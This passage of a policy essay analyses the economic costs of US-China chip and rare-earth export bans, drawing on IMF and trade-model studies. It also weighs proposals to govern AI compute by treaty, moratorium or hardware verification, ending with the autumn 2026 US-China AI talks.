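In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), IMF economists Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues modelled an extreme version of this split, in which rival countries end nearly all their trade with each other in electronics, machinery and transport equipment. In the model, countries lose export markets and pay more for imports, workers and capital move into industries where they are less productive, and companies learn less from foreign research. Together these effects could cost many economies around 5% of GDP.

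The third loss is the hardest to measure. Researchers have used patent citations to estimate how much of each country's research is accessible to the others, and then how that research affected productivity. By their estimate, foreign research added 0.4 to 0.5% a year to labour productivity in the leading countries between 2000 and 2013. They also found that Chinese research had become an important source for the United States, even after they scaled down China's figures because its spending had produced relatively few international patents.

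In the scenarios, the affected countries learn nothing from each other for eight years, and then learning gradually returns to normal over three. Suppose one country's research normally adds 0.1 percentage points a year to another's productivity growth. Losing that contribution over those years would leave the second country's productivity permanently about 1% lower than it would otherwise have been. In a split between only the United States and China, the United States loses almost as much from the lost learning as China does.

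The model's assumption that the two sides learn nothing from each other for eight years is harsh, since Chinese and American researchers can still read each other's papers. But the model leaves out the possibility that the two sides adopt incompatible technical standards, which would make a split hard to reverse.

Góes, of the University of California, San Diego, and Bekkers, of the World Trade Organization, model larger losses in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2023). They assume that companies pick up ideas from their suppliers, so a country's productivity depends partly on whom it buys from. If a factory buys half its inputs from suppliers with a productivity of 100 and half from suppliers with a productivity of 40, it learns from suppliers whose productivity averages 70. If a trade barrier makes it replace the better suppliers with others at 50,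 the average falls to 45.

One simulation divides the world into an eastern and a western bloc based on votes at the United Nations, then raises trade costs until almost all trade between the blocs stops. By 2040, the worst-affected regions are up to 12% worse off. When the split is limited to electronic equipment, the losses shrink to between 0.4% and 1.9%.

The electronics scenario is the closest of these to the chip bans, but it covers far more trade. China and the United States still trade phones, laptops and ordinary chips in enormous quantities. These models therefore suggest that today's bans cost the world well under 1% or 2% of its income. They may underestimate the cost, though, because they treat AI processors like any other electronics. If AI becomes a major source of growth in every industry, a shortage of processors could cost a country much more than its spending on them suggests.

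Under a licensing agreement, a company pays royalties to use another's technology. Lam and Santacreu (2025), in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, find that political distance between countries affects royalty payments even more than trade in goods, especially where courts protect patents poorly. A licensor that fears a broken contract charges more, so fewer companies abroad adopt the technology legally. In the paper's February 2026 revision, the resulting split between countries lowers long-run growth.

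In the model, export controls aren't worthwhile for a government that cares only about its people's consumption. They become worthwhile only if the government also values being ahead of its rival. Even then, the best policy in the 2025 version stops short of a full ban when tighter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely. American officials do value being ahead, so the model doesn't show that their controls are a mistake, but it does imply that they are giving up some of the world's growth, including America's, for a lead.

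### The rare-earth shock of 2010

The best evidence that a ban can redirect research comes from China's earlier restrictions on rare earths. In July 2010 China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. It then halted shipments to Japan, according to reports at the time, after the Japanese coast guard detained a Chinese fishing captain in disputed waters. China mined 98% of the world's rare earths in 2009, so buyers had almost no other suppliers. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the element. China lifted its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

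Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how industries that use rare earths responded. Their March 2026 revision covers the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. Official statistics don't show which industries use rare earths, so they built their own estimates from American data on the rare-earth content of products, some of which government researchers had taken apart to measure. They then calculated how exposed each industry was:

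exposure = sum over elements of (amount needed × difficulty of replacing it)

The amount an industry uses includes rare earths inside the parts it buys. The difficulty score runs from 0 for an element with a perfect substitute to 100 for one with no substitute. If one element scores 90 and another 45, an industry that uses the first is twice as exposed as one that uses the same amount of the second. Makers of motors with dysprosium magnets rank high because nothing else works as well. Makers of nickel-metal hydride batteries are less exposed than their heavy use of lanthanum suggests, since lithium-ion batteries can replace their product.

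To measure research, Alfaro and colleagues collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths or related technologies. They used GPT-4, a language model, to sort the patents by industry and identify inventions that used rare earths more efficiently or helped to replace them. About 60% did one or the other, according to slides they presented in March 2026. For example, General Motors patented a way to coat magnet powder that needs less dysprosium, and Toyota patented an exhaust catalyst without cerium. A South Korean company redesigned a position sensor to work without rare-earth magnets, citing the recent price rise as the reason in its patent.

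The study compares more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had 7.4% more rare-earth-saving patents after the restrictions. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% over eight years, and its productivity also grew faster. In China, where rare earths stayed cheap, exposed industries showed no clear rise in patents or exports.

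Electric cars and wind turbines, which both use rare-earth magnets, were also taking off in these years, so their growth could also explain the surge in new rare-earth patents. Alfaro and colleagues therefore controlled for each industry's total number of patents, its subsidies and the growth of its export markets. They also compared industries with the same industries in China, which the worldwide boom should have affected too. The surge in patents faded after the quotas ended in 2015, even though the boom in electric cars continued. That makes the restrictions a more convincing explanation, although some results for single countries are weak. For example, the rise in American export growth is too small to distinguish from zero.

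### Why scarcity attracted research

A ban could have had the opposite effect. If a material becomes too expensive, companies may stop using it, and an invention that saves it then has few buyers. Whether this happens depends on how readily companies switch to something else (the elasticity of substitution). If technology stays the same,

change in spending on rare earths, relative to labour = (change in relative price)^(1 − elasticity)

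| Elasticity | Relative spending after the price triples |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 73% |
| 0.77 (transport equipment) | Up 28% |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.39 (textiles) | Down 35% |

When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning that each is much less useful without the other. A carmaker can't replace the magnets in a motor with extra workers, so it keeps buying nearly as many magnets at the higher price. An invention that halves the dysprosium in each magnet is now worth more, because the carmaker is spending more on dysprosium. When the elasticity is above 1, companies give up the expensive input so quickly that the market for inventions that save it shrinks.

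Alfaro and colleagues estimated elasticities below 1 for eight of twelve manufacturing industries, including electronics. They used these estimates in a model of world trade in which companies choose what to research. In that model, a Chinese export tax that tripled the price of rare earths abroad shifted the balance of research 19% towards saving rare earths in transport equipment, and 12% away from saving them in textiles.

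They ran the model a second time with technology frozen, to find out how much the new research had helped.

| | Change in consumption with technology frozen | Change when companies could innovate |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |

In Alfaro and colleagues' March 2026 figures, technological adjustment offsets about three quarters of the welfare losses, after subtracting the cost of the research. It also removes three quarters of China's gain, because the rest of the world needs less of what China is taxing.

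These percentages are very small because factories spend so little on rare earths. They also depend on how strongly companies respond with new research, which Alfaro and colleagues set so that the model would match the rise in patents. The model therefore can't confirm the size of that response. It is more useful for explaining why exposed industries could expand their exports while paying more for a key input.

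The new research didn't end the dependence on China. Each product used less rare earth material, but many more products were made, and world use of rare earths roughly doubled between 2010 and 2025. When China restricted exports again in 2025, factories still closed within about two months. This may be partly because research slowed once the quotas ended. The current truce could also slow research, because a magnet maker that receives a Chinese licence every few months has less reason to pay for an alternative.

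### From rare earths to AI chips

Alfaro and colleagues name American restrictions on AI chips as another policy that may backfire. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since chips are hard to replace with engineers or electricity. This lack of substitutes gives a ban its leverage, but it also increases the reward for finding a way around it.

The chip bans differ from the rare earth case in two ways. In 2010 most of the world's leading manufacturers were looking for ways to use less of the rare earths, while the chip bans fall mainly on one country. Chips, unlike rare earths, also keep improving. A motor maker that learned to use half as much dysprosium had solved half of its problem, but a Chinese chip designer that doubles the speed of its processors may find that Nvidia has done the same. Most of the examples below come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei, and in nearly all of them Nvidia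 or another American company is working on something similar.

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 processors in 16 racks, compared with 72 in one Nvidia rack. Each Huawei chip can send only 400 gigabytes per second to the others, against 900 for an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the whole system can move more than twice as much data at once as Nvidia's rack. It uses optical links, which need more power and fail more often than Nvidia's copper ones. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips in late 2026. A system that large can't connect every chip to every other at full speed, so its performance depends on keeping most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

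Large systems would have arrived even without the bans. Google already connects 9,216 of its own processors, using a different layout, and Nvidia plans to connect 576 chips in 2028. The bans probably made Huawei build bigger systems sooner than it would have with better chips. Other countries gain little from this for now, because a buyer who can get Nvidia's chips doesn't need to connect so many weaker ones. Software that divides work well across thousands of chips could be useful elsewhere, if Huawei or its customers publish it.

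It is harder to tell how much the bans have driven the move to cheaper memory. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the American ban on HBM is the obvious reason. But HBM is scarce everywhere. Nvidia sells a workstation chip, the RTX Pro 6000, also without HBM, that has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, and Epoch AI thinks American labs may be using it to process prompts too. Without the ban, the shortage would still have pushed designers to use ordinary memory where they could, though perhaps more slowly. The rest of the world does stand to gain from this change, because any method that makes a model less dependent on fast memory works on everyone's chips.

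The wider chip industry is also moving toward stacking layers of logic. AMD's MI450X puts one logic die on top of another, and Nvidia expects to stack its AI processors before Huawei does. The bans have made Huawei more dependent on stacking. Without access to EUV machines, it hopes that stacking 5 nm-class layers will match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It also wants to put memory directly above or below the processor. Memory normally connects along the edges of a die. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so a large processor can run short of data unless memory connects through its face.

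This work may also help chipmakers outside China, because some of them buy from the same toolmakers. Besi, which sells many of its layer-joining machines to China, had record orders of €250 million in the last quarter of 2025. Each machine it sells there adds to its experience, which benefits its customers in Taiwan and the United States.

Two separate systems seem most likely in software. Nvidia's CUDA is the set of tools that most AI developers use to program its chips. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, before the company was on the Entity List, and the bans later gave it users. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can, partly because CANN is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

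More users should make CANN better, because they find its faults and help Huawei fix them. Without the bans, many of those users would have had no reason to put up with it. Engineers who want a program to run well on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips have to write and test it twice. But if CANN becomes a real alternative to CUDA, it could force Nvidia to charge less.

So far, though, Huawei has been making its chips more like Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 supports the style of parallel programming that CUDA is based on, and Huawei is connecting CANN to PyTorch and other tools that developers already use with Nvidia's hardware. A programmer who works only with such tools might hardly notice which chip is running the code. The two companies' software differs most in the layers closest to the hardware, which fewer people work on but which provide much of the speed.

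Algorithms that save compute have the best chance of benefiting everyone. American labs work on them too, as OpenAI's cheaply trained gpt-oss-120b showed, so the bans can't be the only reason for this work. But a lab with too few chips has a stronger motive to save compute. Similarly, in the rare-earth study, Chinese industries with cheap rare earths showed no clear rise in patents for saving them. Chinese labs have published many of their methods and models, and an American lab can adopt a published method within weeks, far faster than it could build a new factory.

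When Chinese labs publish ways to use less compute, the world benefits, but this also limits how much the bans can backfire. If a Chinese lab halves the compute needed for a given result and publishes the method, American labs can also do twice as much with their much larger stock of chips. China could keep such methods secret, and its draft export controls on AI technology would give it a legal means to do so. Other countries would then lose access to these methods, which are the most valuable by-product of the bans.

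### Which other countries lose most?

For countries outside the dispute, it matters most whether they can keep trading with both sides. Cerdeiro and colleagues calculated how much output would change in the long term as workers and capital move into less productive industries, the second of their three losses. The table gives their results in per cent for a split between the United States and China, and for a split between China and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

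| | US–China split, others trade with both | US–China split, others take sides | OECD–China split, others trade with both | OECD–China split, others take sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.8 | −3.9 |
| United States | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Germany | 0.0 | −3.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| South Korea | 0.1 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Japan | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Malaysia | 0.4 | −1.5 | +4.4 | −0.5 |
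| Mexico | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A country that takes sides joins whichever bloc it trades with more. In the US–China split, that puts Japan and South Korea with China, which is politically implausible. In the OECD–China split, they side with the United States, and South Korea does even worse. It loses 2 to 3% of its output whichever side it joins, because its factories depend on customers and suppliers in both blocs. Mexico gains in every case because it trades mostly with the United States and would face less Chinese competition there.

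Malaysia has the most to lose from being forced to pick a side. It gains 4.4% as a go-between if rich countries stop trading with China, but loses 0.5% if it has to choose. Malaysia has played a similar role in AI on a smaller scale, with American toolmakers building machines there and Chinese companies renting data centres. The November 2026 rule on remote access threatens part of that business.

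*Playing with blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2024) examines how the cost of trading with the United States and China changed between 2015 and 2023. About a quarter of the world's countries moved towards the United States, a quarter moved towards China, and about half belonged to neither bloc. The columns in which other countries trade with both are therefore closer to the present world for most goods, though less so for AI chips.

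In the model by Góes and Bekkers, losses are largest in lower-income regions, because they have more to learn from foreign suppliers and would be cut off from the richest sources of ideas. Latin America would lose significantly more if it moved from the western bloc to the eastern one. The model has no neutral bloc, and it assigns India to China's side based on UN votes, although India trades freely with the West. The 12% figure is therefore best read as a warning about a complete split.

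Lam and Santacreu's findings on licensing point to the same group. Countries with weak patent protection already have trouble attracting licensed technology, and political tension makes foreign companies warier of them. Many poorer countries can also get AI technology by downloading Chinese open-weight models for free. Any chip ban that makes those models worse would hurt these countries, even if they never try to buy a restricted chip.

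### Does the new research make up for the duplication?

Nobody has estimated the two effects together. The IMF model leaves out any attempt to replace lost technology, and the rare-earth model assumes that new technology doesn't spread between countries. Subtracting the gains in one from the losses in the other would therefore be meaningless.

Suppose that each side spends 100 units a year on chip research, all of it on new ideas that both can use. After the bans, China spends 60 of its 100 on recreating foreign machines and parts, and the other side spends 10 on recreating Chinese mineral processing. That leaves 130 for new ideas, and this research would have to be 54% more productive than before to produce as much as the original 200 did.

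Bans may also increase total spending. If China raised its research budget by 49%, as the importers affected by the 2007 rule did, it would have 89 left for new ideas, and the total would be 179. A few good discoveries could then close the gap. But some of the extra money and engineers would come from other useful work.

The most important factor in this calculation is how much China spends on duplicating existing technology, which appears to be a lot. Its EUV prototype, immersion lithography machines and HBM all follow designs that foreign companies have already proved. According to American Affairs, new Chinese factories should be able to use 50% domestic tools by 2028. That would be a large change in who makes the machines, with much less change in what they can do.

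Duplication has some value to other countries because it adds competition and makes supply safer. A second maker of EUV machines would end ASML's monopoly, which could lower prices and reduce the damage if an accident stopped production in the Netherlands. Chinese tools for older chips may already be giving foreign chipmakers a cheaper choice. But these benefits take years of skilled work on problems that someone else has already solved.

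The 2010 response was different because manufacturers mostly looked for ways to use less of the restricted material, and each success was something new. Chinese research on algorithms is the nearest equivalent in AI. The work on larger systems and stacked chips is also partly new, but American companies would probably have done much of it anyway. On present evidence, redirected research recovers part, but probably not all, of what the world loses through duplicated work and smaller markets. A better outcome is most likely if Chinese labs keep finding and publishing ways to save compute.

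## Could chip controls slow AI development by agreement?

Governments have mostly used chip and mineral bans against rivals. Some AI governance researchers want to use similar controls to limit dangerous AI development everywhere, including in the United States. They worry that companies will train AI that people can't control, or that helps terrorists make biological weapons. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers, so governments could agree to allow chip sales only to countries that accept safety rules, or to pause chip production for a while.

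### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases one such scheme on nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), agreed about a decade later, countries that don't comply with the agency's safeguards face restrictions on nuclear imports. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, which would set safety rules and check that countries follow them, and a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of top AI chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant.

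Only the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which control the supply chain, would have to take an active part at first. Others could join by following the agency's rules and tracking their own chips. Under the kind of regulation Belfield has in mind, AI companies would tell their government before starting a very large training run, assess the run's risks, protect the model from theft and let outsiders test it before release. Members could no longer let companies train the largest models in secret, and their chipmakers would lose customers in countries that stayed out.

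Access to chips would give countries a reason to join the agreement and stay in it. Chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, so a country that left would fall further behind each year. The agreement would leave most of the chip trade alone, since Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a top AI chip.

The first step would be a registry of top chips, which could start with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Members would then record who is responsible for each chip, carry out random audits and require security features in new chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only after that.

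Belfield expects some resentment. Critics of the NPT say it unfairly divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not, and chip importers such as Saudi Arabia could say the same of this agreement. China would probably stay out at first. Belfield answers that existing controls already shut China out, and the agreement would offer it a way back in.

That answer has weakened since January 2026, when the United States began to license H200s for China without asking for any limits on Chinese AI development. The Chinese government then left about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. Since it turned down chips it could simply buy, it is unlikely to accept inspections in return for them. Better chips or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese negotiators have asked for, might be a more persuasive offer.

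### Stopping production

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) goes further, and one of its plans is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a possible cause of human extinction. The moratorium's main attraction is that rival governments could easily check compliance. Chip factories are large and use a lot of electricity, so satellite images and power records can show whether one is running, and inspectors wouldn't need to know what anyone's chips were calculating.

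Barnett and colleagues think that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on existing chips or on research into better algorithms. This seems optimistic. By the end of 2025, the leading designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold each year, then after two years those chips could do what would have taken 36 times as many at the start. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly with no new chips to test them on, but they would have to almost stop improving for the delay to last decades.

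A moratorium could also do a lot of damage outside AI. If whole factories closed, most of the lost chips would be ones meant for phones and computers, because AI chips use only a small share of the world's advanced logic dies. Halting only HBM production and CoWoS packaging, which are used almost entirely for AI chips, would do much less harm to other buyers. However, chip designers could partly get around that halt by using ordinary memory, as Huawei has done.

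*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes capping the size of training runs. Its "Compute Pause Button" would work somewhat like a tax system. Laws would set the limit, hardware and licences would enforce it in advance (as employers withhold income tax), and audits would catch those who cheat.

The hard part is choosing the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a possible starting point, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly matched Grok 4, took less than half of that to train. They recognise that any fixed limit will become outdated as methods improve, and suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly. But each time the panel lowers the limit, it will apply to more companies and universities.

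### What inspectors would need to know

Export controls work mainly at the point of sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that they rest on the assumption that officials can check who uses a chip afterwards, notice if someone moves it, and stop banned customers from renting the same computing power elsewhere. The controls provide no means of doing these things. A treaty to slow AI development would need all three abilities, as well as a way to tell what the chips are computing.

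Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows some of the most important.

| Purpose | Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Inspections of data centres | Usable now |
| | Registry of chips; location checks by signal delay | Near term |
| Identify the users | Identity checks by cloud companies | Near term |
| Find out what the chips are doing | Electricity use and cloud billing records | Usable now, but imprecise |
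| | Counters of operations on the chip; proof of how a model was trained | Needs research |
| Stop a violation | Closing a cloud customer's account | Usable now |
| | Off-switches built into chips | Needs research |
| | Requiring several governments to approve a training run | Speculative |

Location tracking is the easiest of these to add. Checking a chip's location by signal delay would require a few dozen servers around the world, and Ansari cites an estimate that setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million. These checks could also satisfy the Chip Security Act now before Congress. Barnett and colleagues rate location tracking as much less ready, probably because they have tamper-resistant hardware in mind. Ansari agrees that such hardware needs more research.

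Finding out what chips are doing is much harder. A data centre's electricity use shows that it is busy, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when an operator tries to disguise the training.

One proposed solution is for chips to keep evidence of the training they do. From time to time, each chip would save a copy of the model's weights and record a short code calculated from them, which would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The developer would later tell inspectors how it had trained the model. The inspectors would pick some chips, repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched the codes.

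Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a company used 1% of its chips for a secret training run and inspectors picked 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one from the secret run would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But this works only for chips the inspectors know about. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the smuggled compute in China is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. If someone could gather all of it and run it at 40% of its top speed, they could do about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in two months, almost three times what Grok 4 is thought to have taken. In practice those chips probably belong to many different owners, but a registry would still start out missing a large number of chips.

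Some of the hardware needed to verify an agreement already exists. Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations and has a protected area that can prove which software it is running. However, Nvidia designed the counters to find faults rather than catch cheats, and the protected area doesn't yet work across the thousands of chips in a large training run.

Off-switches are still only designs. In one of them, about 10,000 small circuits spread across the chip would each need regular permission to keep working. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The owner would have the chip, though, and could try to disable the circuits. A government laboratory could probably do this to a few chips but not to thousands. Ansari therefore thinks it would be enough if tampering left traces that inspectors could find. The greater danger is that a government could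 secretly add a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip of that type.

Off-switches also raise a political problem, because whoever controls them could shut down another country's data centres. Requiring several governments to agree to any shutdown would make this less threatening, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started now, the mechanisms would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and by then China may depend much less on foreign suppliers. A treaty that took effect before then would have to rely on inspections, registries and cloud companies' records.

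Even good monitoring of large data centres might miss training spread over many small ones. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models were far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up as the leading models advance.

### Does a longer American lead buy time for safety?

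The bans might help safety even without a treaty. If American companies were far enough ahead, they could stop to test a dangerous model and fix it before a Chinese company overtook them. This argument assumes that the bans lengthen the lead, that the American companies would use the extra time for safety, and that China wouldn't quickly copy their work.

The bans probably lengthen the lead, though nobody has measured by how much. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, halving a rival's compute would delay it by less than five additional months, and distillation and published methods would reduce that added delay.

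It is more doubtful that American companies would spend the time on safety, because they also compete with one another. If the best Chinese lab is eight months behind but the nearest American rival is only one month behind, the leading company can pause on its own for only a month before the rival catches up. For it to use all eight months, the government would have to make every American company pause. That looks unlikely at present. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

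*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety rules, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures are from early 2025, and harder tests have since shown a wider gap. But even an eight-month lead leaves little time to pass a law or solve a difficult research problem.

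Abiri criticizes deregulation, not chip bans, and a government could have both bans and strict safety rules. The bans would then make the rules easier to defend, because rules that slowed American companies would be less likely to put China ahead. The US government has so far imposed the bans while resisting new rules, so the safety benefit of any extra lead is largely hypothetical.

### Do the bans use up the chokepoint?

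Critics reply that one-sided bans push China to race harder and build its own supply of chips. Other countries would then have nothing to offer China in return for restraint.

The growth of Chinese toolmakers is fairly good evidence that China is building its own supply and that the bans have sped this up. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient, though people who want the curbs lifted have a reason to say so. Ansari also describes a game-theory model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let evasion continue. The model shows that strict controls could plausibly backfire, but it can't establish whether current controls are too strict.

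There is less evidence that the bans have made China race harder. China would probably have wanted leading AI models anyway. A ban can also make a government more determined to race but its companies less able to, and China's chip shortage suggests this has happened.

Chinese self-sufficiency in chips wouldn't necessarily rule out an agreement. The Soviet Union had its own nuclear industry and still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, partly because it didn't want more countries to have nuclear weapons. China could likewise join a chip agreement as a supplier, because it feared what others might build rather than because it needed foreign chips. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese chip factories as well as data centres. The countries that now control the supply chain can still offer chips as an extra incentive, but that offer loses value as Chinese production improves.

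### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China held talks about AI risks in autumn 2026 but left chips out of the September negotiations. At a meeting in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each government warn the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Chinese government has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue.

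Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The day after the meeting, Greer called the chips that need licences "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they weren't really being discussed in the trade negotiations (The Korea Times, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer*, 2026).

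In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. Belfield's proposed agency would also begin with shared safety standards. But the American negotiators were not offering chips, while Belfield's proposal would eventually make access to chips depend on meeting those standards.

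The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its remote-access rule six days after the speech. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the two leaders' meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day produced no new agreement on advanced technology.

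Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials need to negotiate intensively before then to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). That would bring chips into the talks, but as part of a trade dispute rather than a way to limit dangerous AI.
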